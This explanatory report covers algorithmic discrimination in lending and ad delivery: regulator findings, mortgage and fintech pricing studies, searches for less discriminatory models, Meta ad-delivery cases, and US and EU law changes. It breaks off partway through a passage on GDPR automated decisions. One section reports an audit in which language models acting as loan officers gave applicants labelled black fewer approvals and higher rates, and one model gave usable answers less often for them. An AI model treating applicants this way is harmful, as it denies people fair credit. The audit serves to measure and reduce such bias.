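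New York's Department of Financial Services investigated. It read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch until the complaints began. It used a regression to compare men and women with equivalent credit characteristics and found that their results were similar. The department found no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact, but it criticised the bank for poor customer service and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal against a limit.

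The bank could also explain each decision that people had complained to the department about. Lenders score people individually, but many couples assumed that sharing their money entitled them to the same terms. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A spouse who uses a partner's card as an "authorised user" may build a weaker credit history than the partner, even if both pay the bills.

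The regulator's finding rests on far better data than the couples had, and is strong evidence that the bank did not give women worse terms than men with the same credit records. It doesn't establish that men and women received equal credit overall. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. If 60% of husbands and 20% of wives have such a mortgage, husbands' limits average $7,600 and wives' limits average $5,200. A regression that compares people with the same mortgage history would still find no difference between the sexes.

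An analyst who treats the mortgage as what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable will consider that $2,400 gap fair, while one who treats it as what they call a proxy will consider the gap discriminatory. US law generally lets lenders consider credit history because it helps predict repayment. The department did not publish the overall gap between men's and women's limits or its regression results, so outsiders cannot tell how much its adjustments changed the gap.

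The department warned that a lawful score can perpetuate past discrimination. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, seldom report the loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. People in neighbourhoods with few banks are more likely to depend on such lenders, and many of these neighbourhoods are mostly black or Latino. Someone who repays every payday loan may therefore see no improvement in their credit score, while someone who repays a bank loan builds a good one. A regression that compares applicants with equal scores would attribute the resulting gap between these two people to risk rather than discrimination.

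## Credit scoring: measured gaps in price, approval and accuracy

Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 65% of black applicants. Part of the 15-point gap may reflect real differences in risk, because the groups differ in income, savings and debt. Part may arise because the lender's data predict repayment less well for black applicants. The rest comes from the lender's own choices, such as which model it uses and how much profit it adds to each loan. Researchers disagree about the size of each part, and the usual statistics on approvals and interest rates mix all three.

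### Approval gaps after accounting for risk

Using confidential mortgage records, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that risk factors visible in the records explained most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means. Government underwriting software, which does not receive an applicant's race, was also less likely to recommend approving them. The software's recommendations reflected other risk factors that the researchers could not see directly, and these explained at least some of the remaining gap.

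Another study of US mortgages, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, gives more weight to lenders' behaviour. Minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank. The gaps were smaller where lenders used automated underwriting.

As in the Apple Card case, a comparison of applicants with equal credit scores can mistake errors in the scores for differences in risk.

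### Noisier scores for people with thin files

A lender that knows little about an applicant has to fall back on the average. Suppose true creditworthiness averages 600 points in two groups, with a standard deviation of 50 in each. People in group A have long credit histories. People in group B have "thin files", with few loans or only a few years of records. The lender's best estimate for each person is:

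estimate = 600 + w × (file score − 600)

The file score is the score based on the person's records, and w is the share of the variation in file scores that reflects true creditworthiness rather than noise. In this example, w is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 640.

If a good payer in each group has a true creditworthiness and a file score of 680, the lender estimates 664 for the one in group A and approves the loan, but estimates 632 for the one in group B and refuses. If scores follow a bell curve, the lender approves about 19% of group A and 10% of group B, although the groups are equally creditworthy. Its estimates are still right on average, since people with an estimate of 632 have an average true creditworthiness of 632 in both groups.

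Thin files can also raise a group's approval rate. With a cut-off of 580, the lender would approve about 67% of group A and 74% of group B, because thin files also pull bad payers' scores up towards the average. Thin files lower a group's approval rate only when the cut-off is above the group's average score.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this problem in the credit records of 50 million US consumers. They inferred race from names and addresses. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

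The study also measured how often a widely used credit score ranked a defaulter as riskier than someone who paid. This rate was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. If the score ranked 80% of such pairs correctly for non-minority applicants, it would rank about 74% correctly for minority applicants.

Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 variables, to test whether the accuracy gap arises because lenders fit one model to everyone, using data that come mostly from the majority. Fitting a separate model to each group hardly narrowed the gap, and neither did giving the smaller groups more weight. Differences in the credit files, such as their length, past defaults and the variety of loans, explained about half of the gap. A lender therefore could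 not close most of the gap by adding race to its model.

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants just below the cut-off were. Banks make more loans shortly before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires them to serve all parts of their communities. These extra loans show how well applicants whom banks would normally refuse repay their debts. From these and other data, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. In their simulation, making scores equally precise for everyone shrank the approval gap by up to half, with each group's true risk unchanged.

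The simulation depends on assumptions, including that noise follows a bell curve, but it is the most direct estimate of how much measurement error matters. It also complicates the finding that risk explains most refusals, since an applicant's score can be low partly because their credit file is thin. A refusal then keeps the file thin, so the next score is noisy too.

### Prices when someone else bears the risk

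Researchers can isolate the lender's choices by studying loans on which the lender does not bear the risk of default. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages and charge lenders a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, the lender pays the same fee for each, so default risk cannot justify charging one of them more.

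*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used this comparison and found that black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk. It estimated that the difference cost them more than $450 million a year, including on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The gap at online lenders was about the same as at other lenders for loans guaranteed by the two companies, but smaller for FHA loans in some periods.

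An earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), put the gap at 7.9 basis points for home purchases and 3.6 for refinancing, and the total at $765 million a year. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a gap of 7.9 adds about $237 to the first year's interest on a $300,000 mortgage. The researchers suggested that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to borrowers who seem unlikely to shop around, either of which a model could do without a race variable.

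Both the approval and the price results are disputed. The 2019 version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper attributed to discrimination between 0.74 million and 1.3 million refusals of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, none of them by online lenders. Bhutta and colleagues, however, found only a small approval gap that risk might not explain. On price, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports almost no difference in cost. Comparing interest rates can also mislead if one group more often pays an upfront fee to get a lower rate.

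Where the lender or its investors do bear the risk, researchers can compare profits instead. If interest rates match risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, with race and sex inferred from names and other data:

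| Borrowers | Annual return on their loans |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, the platform charged black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. Accepting lower returns on safer loans would not explain this pattern, because black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and the platform had set higher profit targets for them.

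The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same data without race or sex. The model underestimated risk for black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders from doing this. Leaving out sex therefore cost women money here, and the Finnish score that used sex directly had favoured them.

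These results are consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that adding race did little for accuracy. Blattner and Nelson measured how well a score ranks people within a group. A score can rank people well and still be too high or too low for the group as a whole. Adding race and sex corrected this group-wide error.

The profit test covers only people who got loans, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly refused others. A lower return on loans to black borrowers means that their interest rates were low relative to the losses on those loans, not that they paid lower rates than white borrowers.

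### Who gains from machine learning

When a lender replaces a simple model with machine learning, estimated risk falls for some borrowers and rises for others. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (*Predictably Unequal?*, 2022) distinguish two reasons why the change might affect racial groups differently. The new model may fit the true relationship between finances and default more closely, which they call flexibility. It may also combine other variables to infer a borrower's race when the lender has left race out of the data, which they call triangulation.

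A model's flexibility alone can produce unequal results. Suppose default rates are 2% for people with low debts, 3% for medium debts and 10% for high debts. If 30% of applicants have low debts, 40% medium and 30% high, a straight-line model cannot match these rates, and its best fit predicts 0.8%, 4.8% and 8.8%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so it rates people with medium debts as safer than the straight-line model does and everyone else as riskier.

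Suppose the applicants come from two groups of equal size with the same average debt. In group A, 60% have medium debts, compared with only 20% in group B, where the rest are split evenly between low and high debts. The new model benefits 60% of group A and 20% of group B without detecting anyone's group.

Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages using traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simulated market, machine learning widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups. They attribute this mainly to the model's greater flexibility in relating borrowers' characteristics to default, rather than to its ability to infer race. Hiding race more thoroughly would therefore have prevented little of the increase.

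The researchers also reported, in a column for VoxEU, that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages in the first place. A lender could therefore narrow its approval gap but widen its price gap with the same model. The simulation assumes that lenders set prices by predicted risk, so it leaves out the pricing choices that Bartlett and colleagues studied.

### Language models as loan officers

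The mortgage experiment with language models, described earlier, rules out real differences in risk as an explanation for racial gaps because it compared applications that differed only in the applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, with the applicant labelled black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

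They also tested applications in which the only clue to race was a name or a city, the test that matters most for a lender that withholds race. For cities, they compared those with the largest and smallest black population shares in each state.

| Clue to race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 percentage points | 35 basis points |
| Name | 1.3 percentage points | 10 basis points |
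| City | Not significant | 6 basis points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 14 basis points |

All the gaps disadvantaged black applicants or, in the city test, applicants from the city with more black residents. When race was stated, the gaps were larger for applicants with weak credit. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. That difference in interest would cost a black borrower about $35,700 over a 30-year mortgage of average size.

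The name result suggests that the model inferred race unprompted and used it, though a name can also indicate social class. The city result is weaker evidence about race because cities differ in many other ways that affect lending.

Among 1,000 mortgages from 2022, black and white borrowers were late with payments at similar rates, so the repayment records did not justify the model's penalty. When the researchers left race out of these applications and adjusted for credit risk, they found no racial gap in the interest rates the model suggested. However, the sample included only approved loans and may have been too small to reveal a modest difference in late payments.

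Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher interest rates for applicants labelled black. Approval gaps varied more between models. Meta's smaller model approved everyone, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 9.8 percentage points, larger than that of Anthropic's smaller model. Opus also gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications labelled black, compared with nearly all of those labelled white, a difference that a lender would miss if it measured only the usable answers.

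An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, and an instruction to use no bias worked better. Bowen and colleagues tested both with stated race, which a model can easily identify and ignore. The tests do not establish that an instruction would work when the only clue to race is a name.

All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them, so the sizes of the gaps are little evidence of how a model that a lender would use now would perform. The method still applies, and a lender could repeat it whenever it changes its model or prompt.

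### The search for less discriminatory models

Two models can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 10 good payers, but one refuses 8 from group B and 2 from group A, while the other refuses 5 from each. If the lender uses the first, the extra refusals in group B come from its choice of model, not from risk. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate but less discriminatory one almost always exists, so firms should have to look for it.

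*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) turns that search into an optimisation problem. The software looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good payers refused. Compared with the lender's existing model, the new one must not refuse more good payers overall or approve more people who would default. The software searches only models that add up weighted variables, as a scorecard does. Among these, it can find the best alternative or, given enough time, prove that none exists.

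The researchers ran 18 tests on three public datasets, with two types of existing model and three kinds of market conditions. The tests compared men and women in two datasets, and people with and without thin credit files in the third. None measured racial gaps. The software found a model with a smaller gap in every test, and in 15 of them the gap was also smaller on data it had not used in the search.

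One of the largest improvements came from the thin-file data:

| | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, data used in the search | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap between groups, new data | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Good payers refused, new data | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Defaulters approved, new data | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Most of the reduction remained on new data, but both kinds of error rose by about a point. The alternative model met the lender's requirements only on the data used to find it. Gillis and colleagues therefore treat such a model as evidence that the lender should revisit its own, rather than as a finished replacement.

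This instability is one of the main objections to the search. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that anyone with past records can nearly always build a model that looks both fairer and more accurate on those records. In the extreme case, the model memorises who repaid. They propose that a court should ask how an alternative would probably perform on future applicants, which requires judgement as well as measurement.

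Laufer and colleagues prove that a lender can argue that accuracy makes an approval gap unavoidable only if its model is above a certain level of accuracy, which they think real models seldom reach. For example, if 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people and has a 10-point gap. Closing it would mean refusing good payers or approving defaulters. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the best alternative model can take an impractical amount of computation, but getting close to it need not.

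Sceptics add that a lender could go on training models forever in the hope of a small improvement. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, reply with a rule for when to stop:

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it / value of reducing the gap by one unit

The lender cannot know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit for it from the models trained so far. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The rule covers only repeated training by one procedure, but *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search to different families of models, using mortgage lending as its example. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access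 Constraints* (2025) studies how a claimant outside the firm, with little data and limited access to the model, could show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Practice lags behind these methods. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in US lending. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firms removed one variable at a time and retrained the model. A few firms compared thousands of candidates and picked the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. One lender often did not test at all when a model used ordinary credit data.

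The result of a search for a less discriminatory model depends heavily on how much accuracy the lender will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that firms use. Some accept a loss of one or two percentage points, some accept any result within the existing model's margin of error, and others accept an alternative that still beats an earlier version of their own system. Upstart and its monitor had disagreed over how much loss to accept.

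Some lenders accept no loss in a model's performance to reduce a racial gap. One person told Black and colleagues that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy as meaningful. Another objected that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce the gap.

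## How courts and regulators have ruled

What the law treats as discrimination determines whether a lender must give up a little accuracy to narrow a racial gap, or whether a platform must correct a skewed ad audience. The law differs between advertising and credit, and between the United States and Europe.

### Is a platform responsible for skew that no advertiser requested?

Two US courts and two European equality bodies have considered this question in cases about ads on Meta's platforms.

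| Decision | Ads | Outcome | Factual basis | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Court of Appeal, *Liapes v. Facebook*, September 2023 | Insurance | Claims of age and sex discrimination can go ahead | Allegations that the court assumed to be true | Binding on California trial courts |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, February 2025 | Jobs | Indirect sex discrimination | Test ads | Not binding |
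| Superior Court of the District of Columbia, July 2025 | Colleges | Claims of race discrimination can go ahead | Allegations that the court assumed to be true | Applies to this case only |
| French Defender of Rights, October 2025 | Jobs | Indirect sex discrimination | Test ads | Not binding |

When a US defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit before anyone presents evidence, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would break the law. Both US courts let the claims continue without finding that Facebook had done what the plaintiffs alleged. The European bodies made findings but cannot enforce them.

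Facebook's main defence in the United States was Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. The section protects online services from being held liable as publishers of material that others supplied.

Samantha Liapes, a Facebook user, alleged that she had missed insurance ads because of her age and sex. She said that some insurers had used Facebook's targeting menu to exclude women or older people, and that Facebook's own delivery system also relied on age and sex. A California court held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook from these claims, because Facebook had collected the traits, built the tools that sorted people by them and used those tools to deliver the ads. Much of the case concerns traits that users had stated and advertisers had selected, so it is only partly about skew in ad delivery that advertisers did not request.

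The *Complaint* (2025) by the Equal Rights Center, a Washington civil rights group, concerns only ad delivery. It relies on the 2024 audit of education ads to allege that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads towards black users and public colleges' ads towards white users. Meta answered that it was not responsible for ads the colleges had supplied.

Judge Yvonne Williams rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She read Section 230 as covering only harm that originates in other people's content. The group suing Meta objected to the company's choice of who saw the ads, not to their content. The claim could not have arisen without the ads, but she held that this was not enough to bring it under Section 230.

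Other courts have given platforms more protection. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about posts by Hamas, a federal appeals court in New York held that using an algorithm to match content to users is part of publishing. If a higher court applied that reasoning to the case over college ads, Meta could win without anyone examining its algorithm.

Meta also argued that the claim belonged under the narrower provision on discriminatory advertisements in the District's Human Rights Act. That provision covers ads indicating that a business will refuse some customers, which the college ads did not do. Williams therefore applied the general rule that a business must give people equal enjoyment of its services, in this case the delivery of personalised ads. She also allowed a separate claim that Meta misled black users by saying it chose ads for their relevance.

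Meta objected that the complaint did not mention how many black users in the District had received the ads, if any. Williams left that question for a later stage. The evidence does have a gap here, because the 2024 audit used voters in other states. Her order gave Meta until August 14, 2025 to answer the complaint. To win, the Equal Rights Center would have to prove that the steering happened in Washington and show what caused it.

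### Global Witness's test ads

The European cases began with job ads that the campaign group Global Witness bought on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, advertised them with gender-neutral words and pictures, and checked after about a week who had seen the ads. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

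The tests covered the Netherlands, France, Ireland, Britain, India and South Africa, according to KVIA, a US television station. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, overall, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs that men usually do, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs that women usually do, such as preschool teacher.

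Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes used these results in four complaints to the equality body and the data protection authority in each country.

According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Dutch institute reasoned that showing people job ads is a service, so Meta must provide it without sex discrimination. The institute found that Global Witness's results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. It also found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

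Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm used age, sex, location and interests, among other data. MediaLaws quotes a Meta spokesperson who pointed to the company's ban on targeting job ads by gender, but the complaint was about which users the algorithm showed the ads to.

The burden of proof probably decided the case. Global Witness compared different jobs, so its figures cannot rule out that men were more likely to click on the ads for mechanics. To prove why the audiences differed, the complainants would have needed click records that only Meta has. But once the presumption applied, the lack of an adequate explanation counted against Meta. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the institute found no age discrimination.

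In its guidance for recruiters, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) holds employers responsible for discrimination by the algorithms they use. An employer that advertises on Facebook might therefore share responsibility for a skew in who sees its ads, even if it did not request the skew and cannot easily detect it.

Neither European decision forces Meta to change its system. The French Defender of Rights gave the company three months, ending in early 2026, to correct the problem, but it cannot impose fines. Anadolu Agency's October 2026 report mentions the deadline but no correction by Meta, and no ruling from either data protection authority. A ruling from one of them could have more effect, because data protection authorities can fine companies.

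### Is acting on an inferred trait disparate treatment?

The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act forbids businesses to deny equal service "wholly or partially" because of a person's "actual or perceived" race. Because the Act covers perceived race, a business that guesses someone's race and denies them equal service on that basis can break the law even when the guess is wrong.

The Equal Rights Center makes two claims under the act. It alleges disparate treatment, arguing that Meta delivers ads partly according to users' race, perceived race or proxies for race. It also alleges disparate impact, arguing that the delivery system produces an unequal result even if the system is neutral.

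To support the treatment claim, the complaint lists data Meta records from which it could infer race, including which groups people join, such as "Black Girls RUN! Washington, D.C.", and how long they spend there. The complaint also alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, sent Meta information about students' ethnicity. These allegations concern what Tschantz calls capacity, and would not prove that the delivery system used the data to decide who saw a college ad.

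Williams found that the complaint covered each element of the treatment claim. It alleged that Meta's platforms were open to the public, that ad delivery was a service, that black users did not receive it equally, and that the reason was their actual or perceived race. Since she had to assume the last allegation was true, she did not have to decide whether predicting clicks from behaviour that correlates with race amounts to acting on race.

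For the impact claim, the judge required the complaint to identify a specific practice and allege that it caused a disparity. She found the delivery algorithm specific enough, and the complaint alleged that it caused the disparity. Meta had argued that the complaint did not show an *unjustified* impact, but the order does not discuss what would justify one.

Meta also argued that the complaint did not adequately allege intentional discrimination. The argument for that view is that a system that predicts clicks acts on expected interest and need not infer a user's race. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", an action's adverse effects on a group. *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, so it does not settle the meaning of the District's statute.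 But if the District's courts adopted its test, the intentional discrimination claim could fail even if Meta knew that the ads were skewed.

Suppose one ad delivery system estimates each user's race and uses the estimate to choose between college ads, while another predicts clicks from the pages people have liked and never estimates race. Both could show the same ads to the same people. The first acts on perceived race, while the second is disparate treatment only if the law counts unintended use of proxies. A court would probably need evidence of how the systems work internally to tell them apart.

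The Dutch case leaves a similar question open, because an algorithm that uses sex as one of many inputs to predict clicks falls somewhere between direct and indirect discrimination. Meta accepted that sex could be among the algorithm's data, and the institute's guidance describes selecting people by sex as direct discrimination, which is nearly always unlawful. But the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, and the institute ruled on that basis, finding that it had occurred. The difference matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing a good enough reason for the practice.

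### Does an unequal effect alone count in US credit law?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex, age and other protected traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also covered disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A lender could use a practice with an unequal effect if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way.

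The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. The rule followed Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

Under the new rule, a neutral criterion violates ECOA only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait. A lender that used college default rates because they predict repayment would not be liable, even if this disadvantaged black applicants and an equally accurate alternative existed, unless it chose them in order to reject black applicants. Outside mortgage lending, the rule therefore removes lenders' main reason under federal law to look for less discriminatory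 models.

The CFPB bases its reading of ECOA on *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision. The Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of an action, not just to a person's state of mind, and when that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The bureau finds no reference to consequences in ECOA's text.

| Law | Key wording | Does an unequal effect count? |
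|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act of 1964, employment | "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status | Yes (Supreme Court, 1971) |
| Fair Housing Act, sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" a home | Yes (Supreme Court, 2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, home loans | "discriminate" because of race | Yes (Supreme Court, 2015) |
| ECOA | "discriminate" on the basis of race | Undecided by the Supreme Court; no, according to the CFPB |

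The provision on home loans has no wording about effects either, which is a problem for the CFPB. The bureau replies that a neighbouring clause, which protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. ECOA's own exceptions, such as permission to ask about marital status for certain purposes, protect lenders from disparate treatment claims, so they do not imply that disparate impact claims exist.

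The bureau also argued on constitutional grounds that a lender fearing liability for unequal results may adjust its decisions by race to avoid them, which could itself be unlawful discrimination. Opponents answered that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, argues that ECOA's text does cover discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, a 1971 employment decision, shortly before Congress passed ECOA. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the credit law. Regulators of both parties then accepted the effects test for decades, and commenters pointed out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

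Commenters also noted that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the requirement could refer to degrees of intent, such as the difference between deliberate and reckless acts.

Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. The home-loan provision is so similar to ECOA that the bureau's distinction depends heavily on the clause about appraisers, which Congress added years after the original provision. But in 2015 the Supreme Court also relied on the fact that all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted impact claims under the Fair Housing Act before Congress amended it. ECOA has no comparable record. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions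 on other grounds. Two more only assumed the claims were possible.

Many of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule, and some warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the lending decision. The CFPB replied that lenders remain liable if they use neutral rules as proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that liability for unintentional unequal effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit. It added that if some unequal effects now have no remedy, that is a result of Congress's choice.

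This reply has limits when a model learns to use proxies without instruction. Nobody designed the proxy, so an applicant would have to show that the lender applied it with a discriminatory purpose. The bureau does not settle whether keeping the model after a test reveals the proxy would be enough to show that purpose. A lender that never runs such a test would produce less evidence against itself.

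Some industry groups wanted the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race, as they do with BISG, to check their own decisions for discrimination. The CFPB declined to add this guidance to the regulation.

**Ads for credit.** Regulation B also forbids lenders from discouraging people from applying because of a protected trait. The ban used to cover "acts or practices" as well as statements. It now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they suggest worse treatment for a protected group. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging people outside the intended audience.

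Suppose a bank shows an ad for a low-interest credit card only to users whom a platform has labelled as probably white. Black users don't see the ad, so no statement discourages them from applying. The National Consumer Law Center expects more "digital redlining" of this kind. The bank could still face a claim under older civil rights laws, but those require proof of intentional discrimination. People who never saw the ad would also have to learn that it existed before they could bring a claim.

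### Lawsuits and the laws that still reach effects

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington in May 2026. The alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the bureau did not follow the required procedure, for example by failing to answer important comments. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Relman Colfax, one of the law firms in the case, had monitored Upstart's model.

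A second lawsuit followed on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as widening the legal battle over the rule.

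Even if both lawsuits fail, lenders will still have to consider the effects of their models in several situations:

- **Mortgages and other loans tied to a home.** The Fair Housing Act covers these, including home equity loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the act.
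- **Cards, car loans, student loans and other credit.** Protection depends on the state. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives New York and Illinois as examples of states where courts and agencies have allowed impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.
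- **Private lawsuits under ECOA.** Borrowers can still argue that the statute covers effects. Since *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision of 2024, judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a law.

Two people who submit the same application in different states could therefore have different rights. Under state law, a New Yorker could challenge a car lender's use of postcodes by showing its unequal effect. An applicant in a state without such a law would first have to persuade a federal court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

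Other parts of Regulation B remain, including the requirement that lenders tell applicants why they were refused. An accurate notice can show that a model used a particular variable, but not how that variable affects different groups.

### Is an inferred trait sensitive data?

European data protection law can restrict an inference before anyone shows that it led to unequal treatment. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars firms from processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, but not data that reveal only sex or age.

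In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that information is sensitive if it can indirectly reveal a protected trait. A Lithuanian law required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an authority published parts of the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might deduce the declarant's sexual orientation.

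In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court took a similar approach to visits to websites and apps that relate to a sensitive category. It held that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect and even if the company did not set out to obtain it, so a wrong guess about someone's religion can still involve sensitive data.

Neither judgment specifies how strong a clue has to be. A partner's name is usually a strong clue to sexual orientation, while a Like for "Britney Spears" is a weak one. Counting every weak clue would make most browsing records sensitive data, but counting only strong ones would let a firm combine many weak clues in a model, as Kosinski and colleagues did, with far fewer restrictions. Courts could instead look at how the firm uses the data, and treat Likes as sensitive once it uses them to estimate sexual orientation.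 That approach would still not cover a model that predicts clicks without producing such an estimate.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even if the user consents. An advertiser therefore cannot lawfully use a platform's estimate of people's ethnicity to choose an audience. Whether the ban also covers a delivery system that relies on proxies for ethnicity again depends on how broadly courts read C-184/20. The ban would not have prevented the skew in Global Witness's job ads, because sex does not count as sensitive data. Article 28 bans ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child.

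### Credit scores as automated decisions

Two further EU rulings give people rights over credit scores whether or not the scores use sensitive data. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

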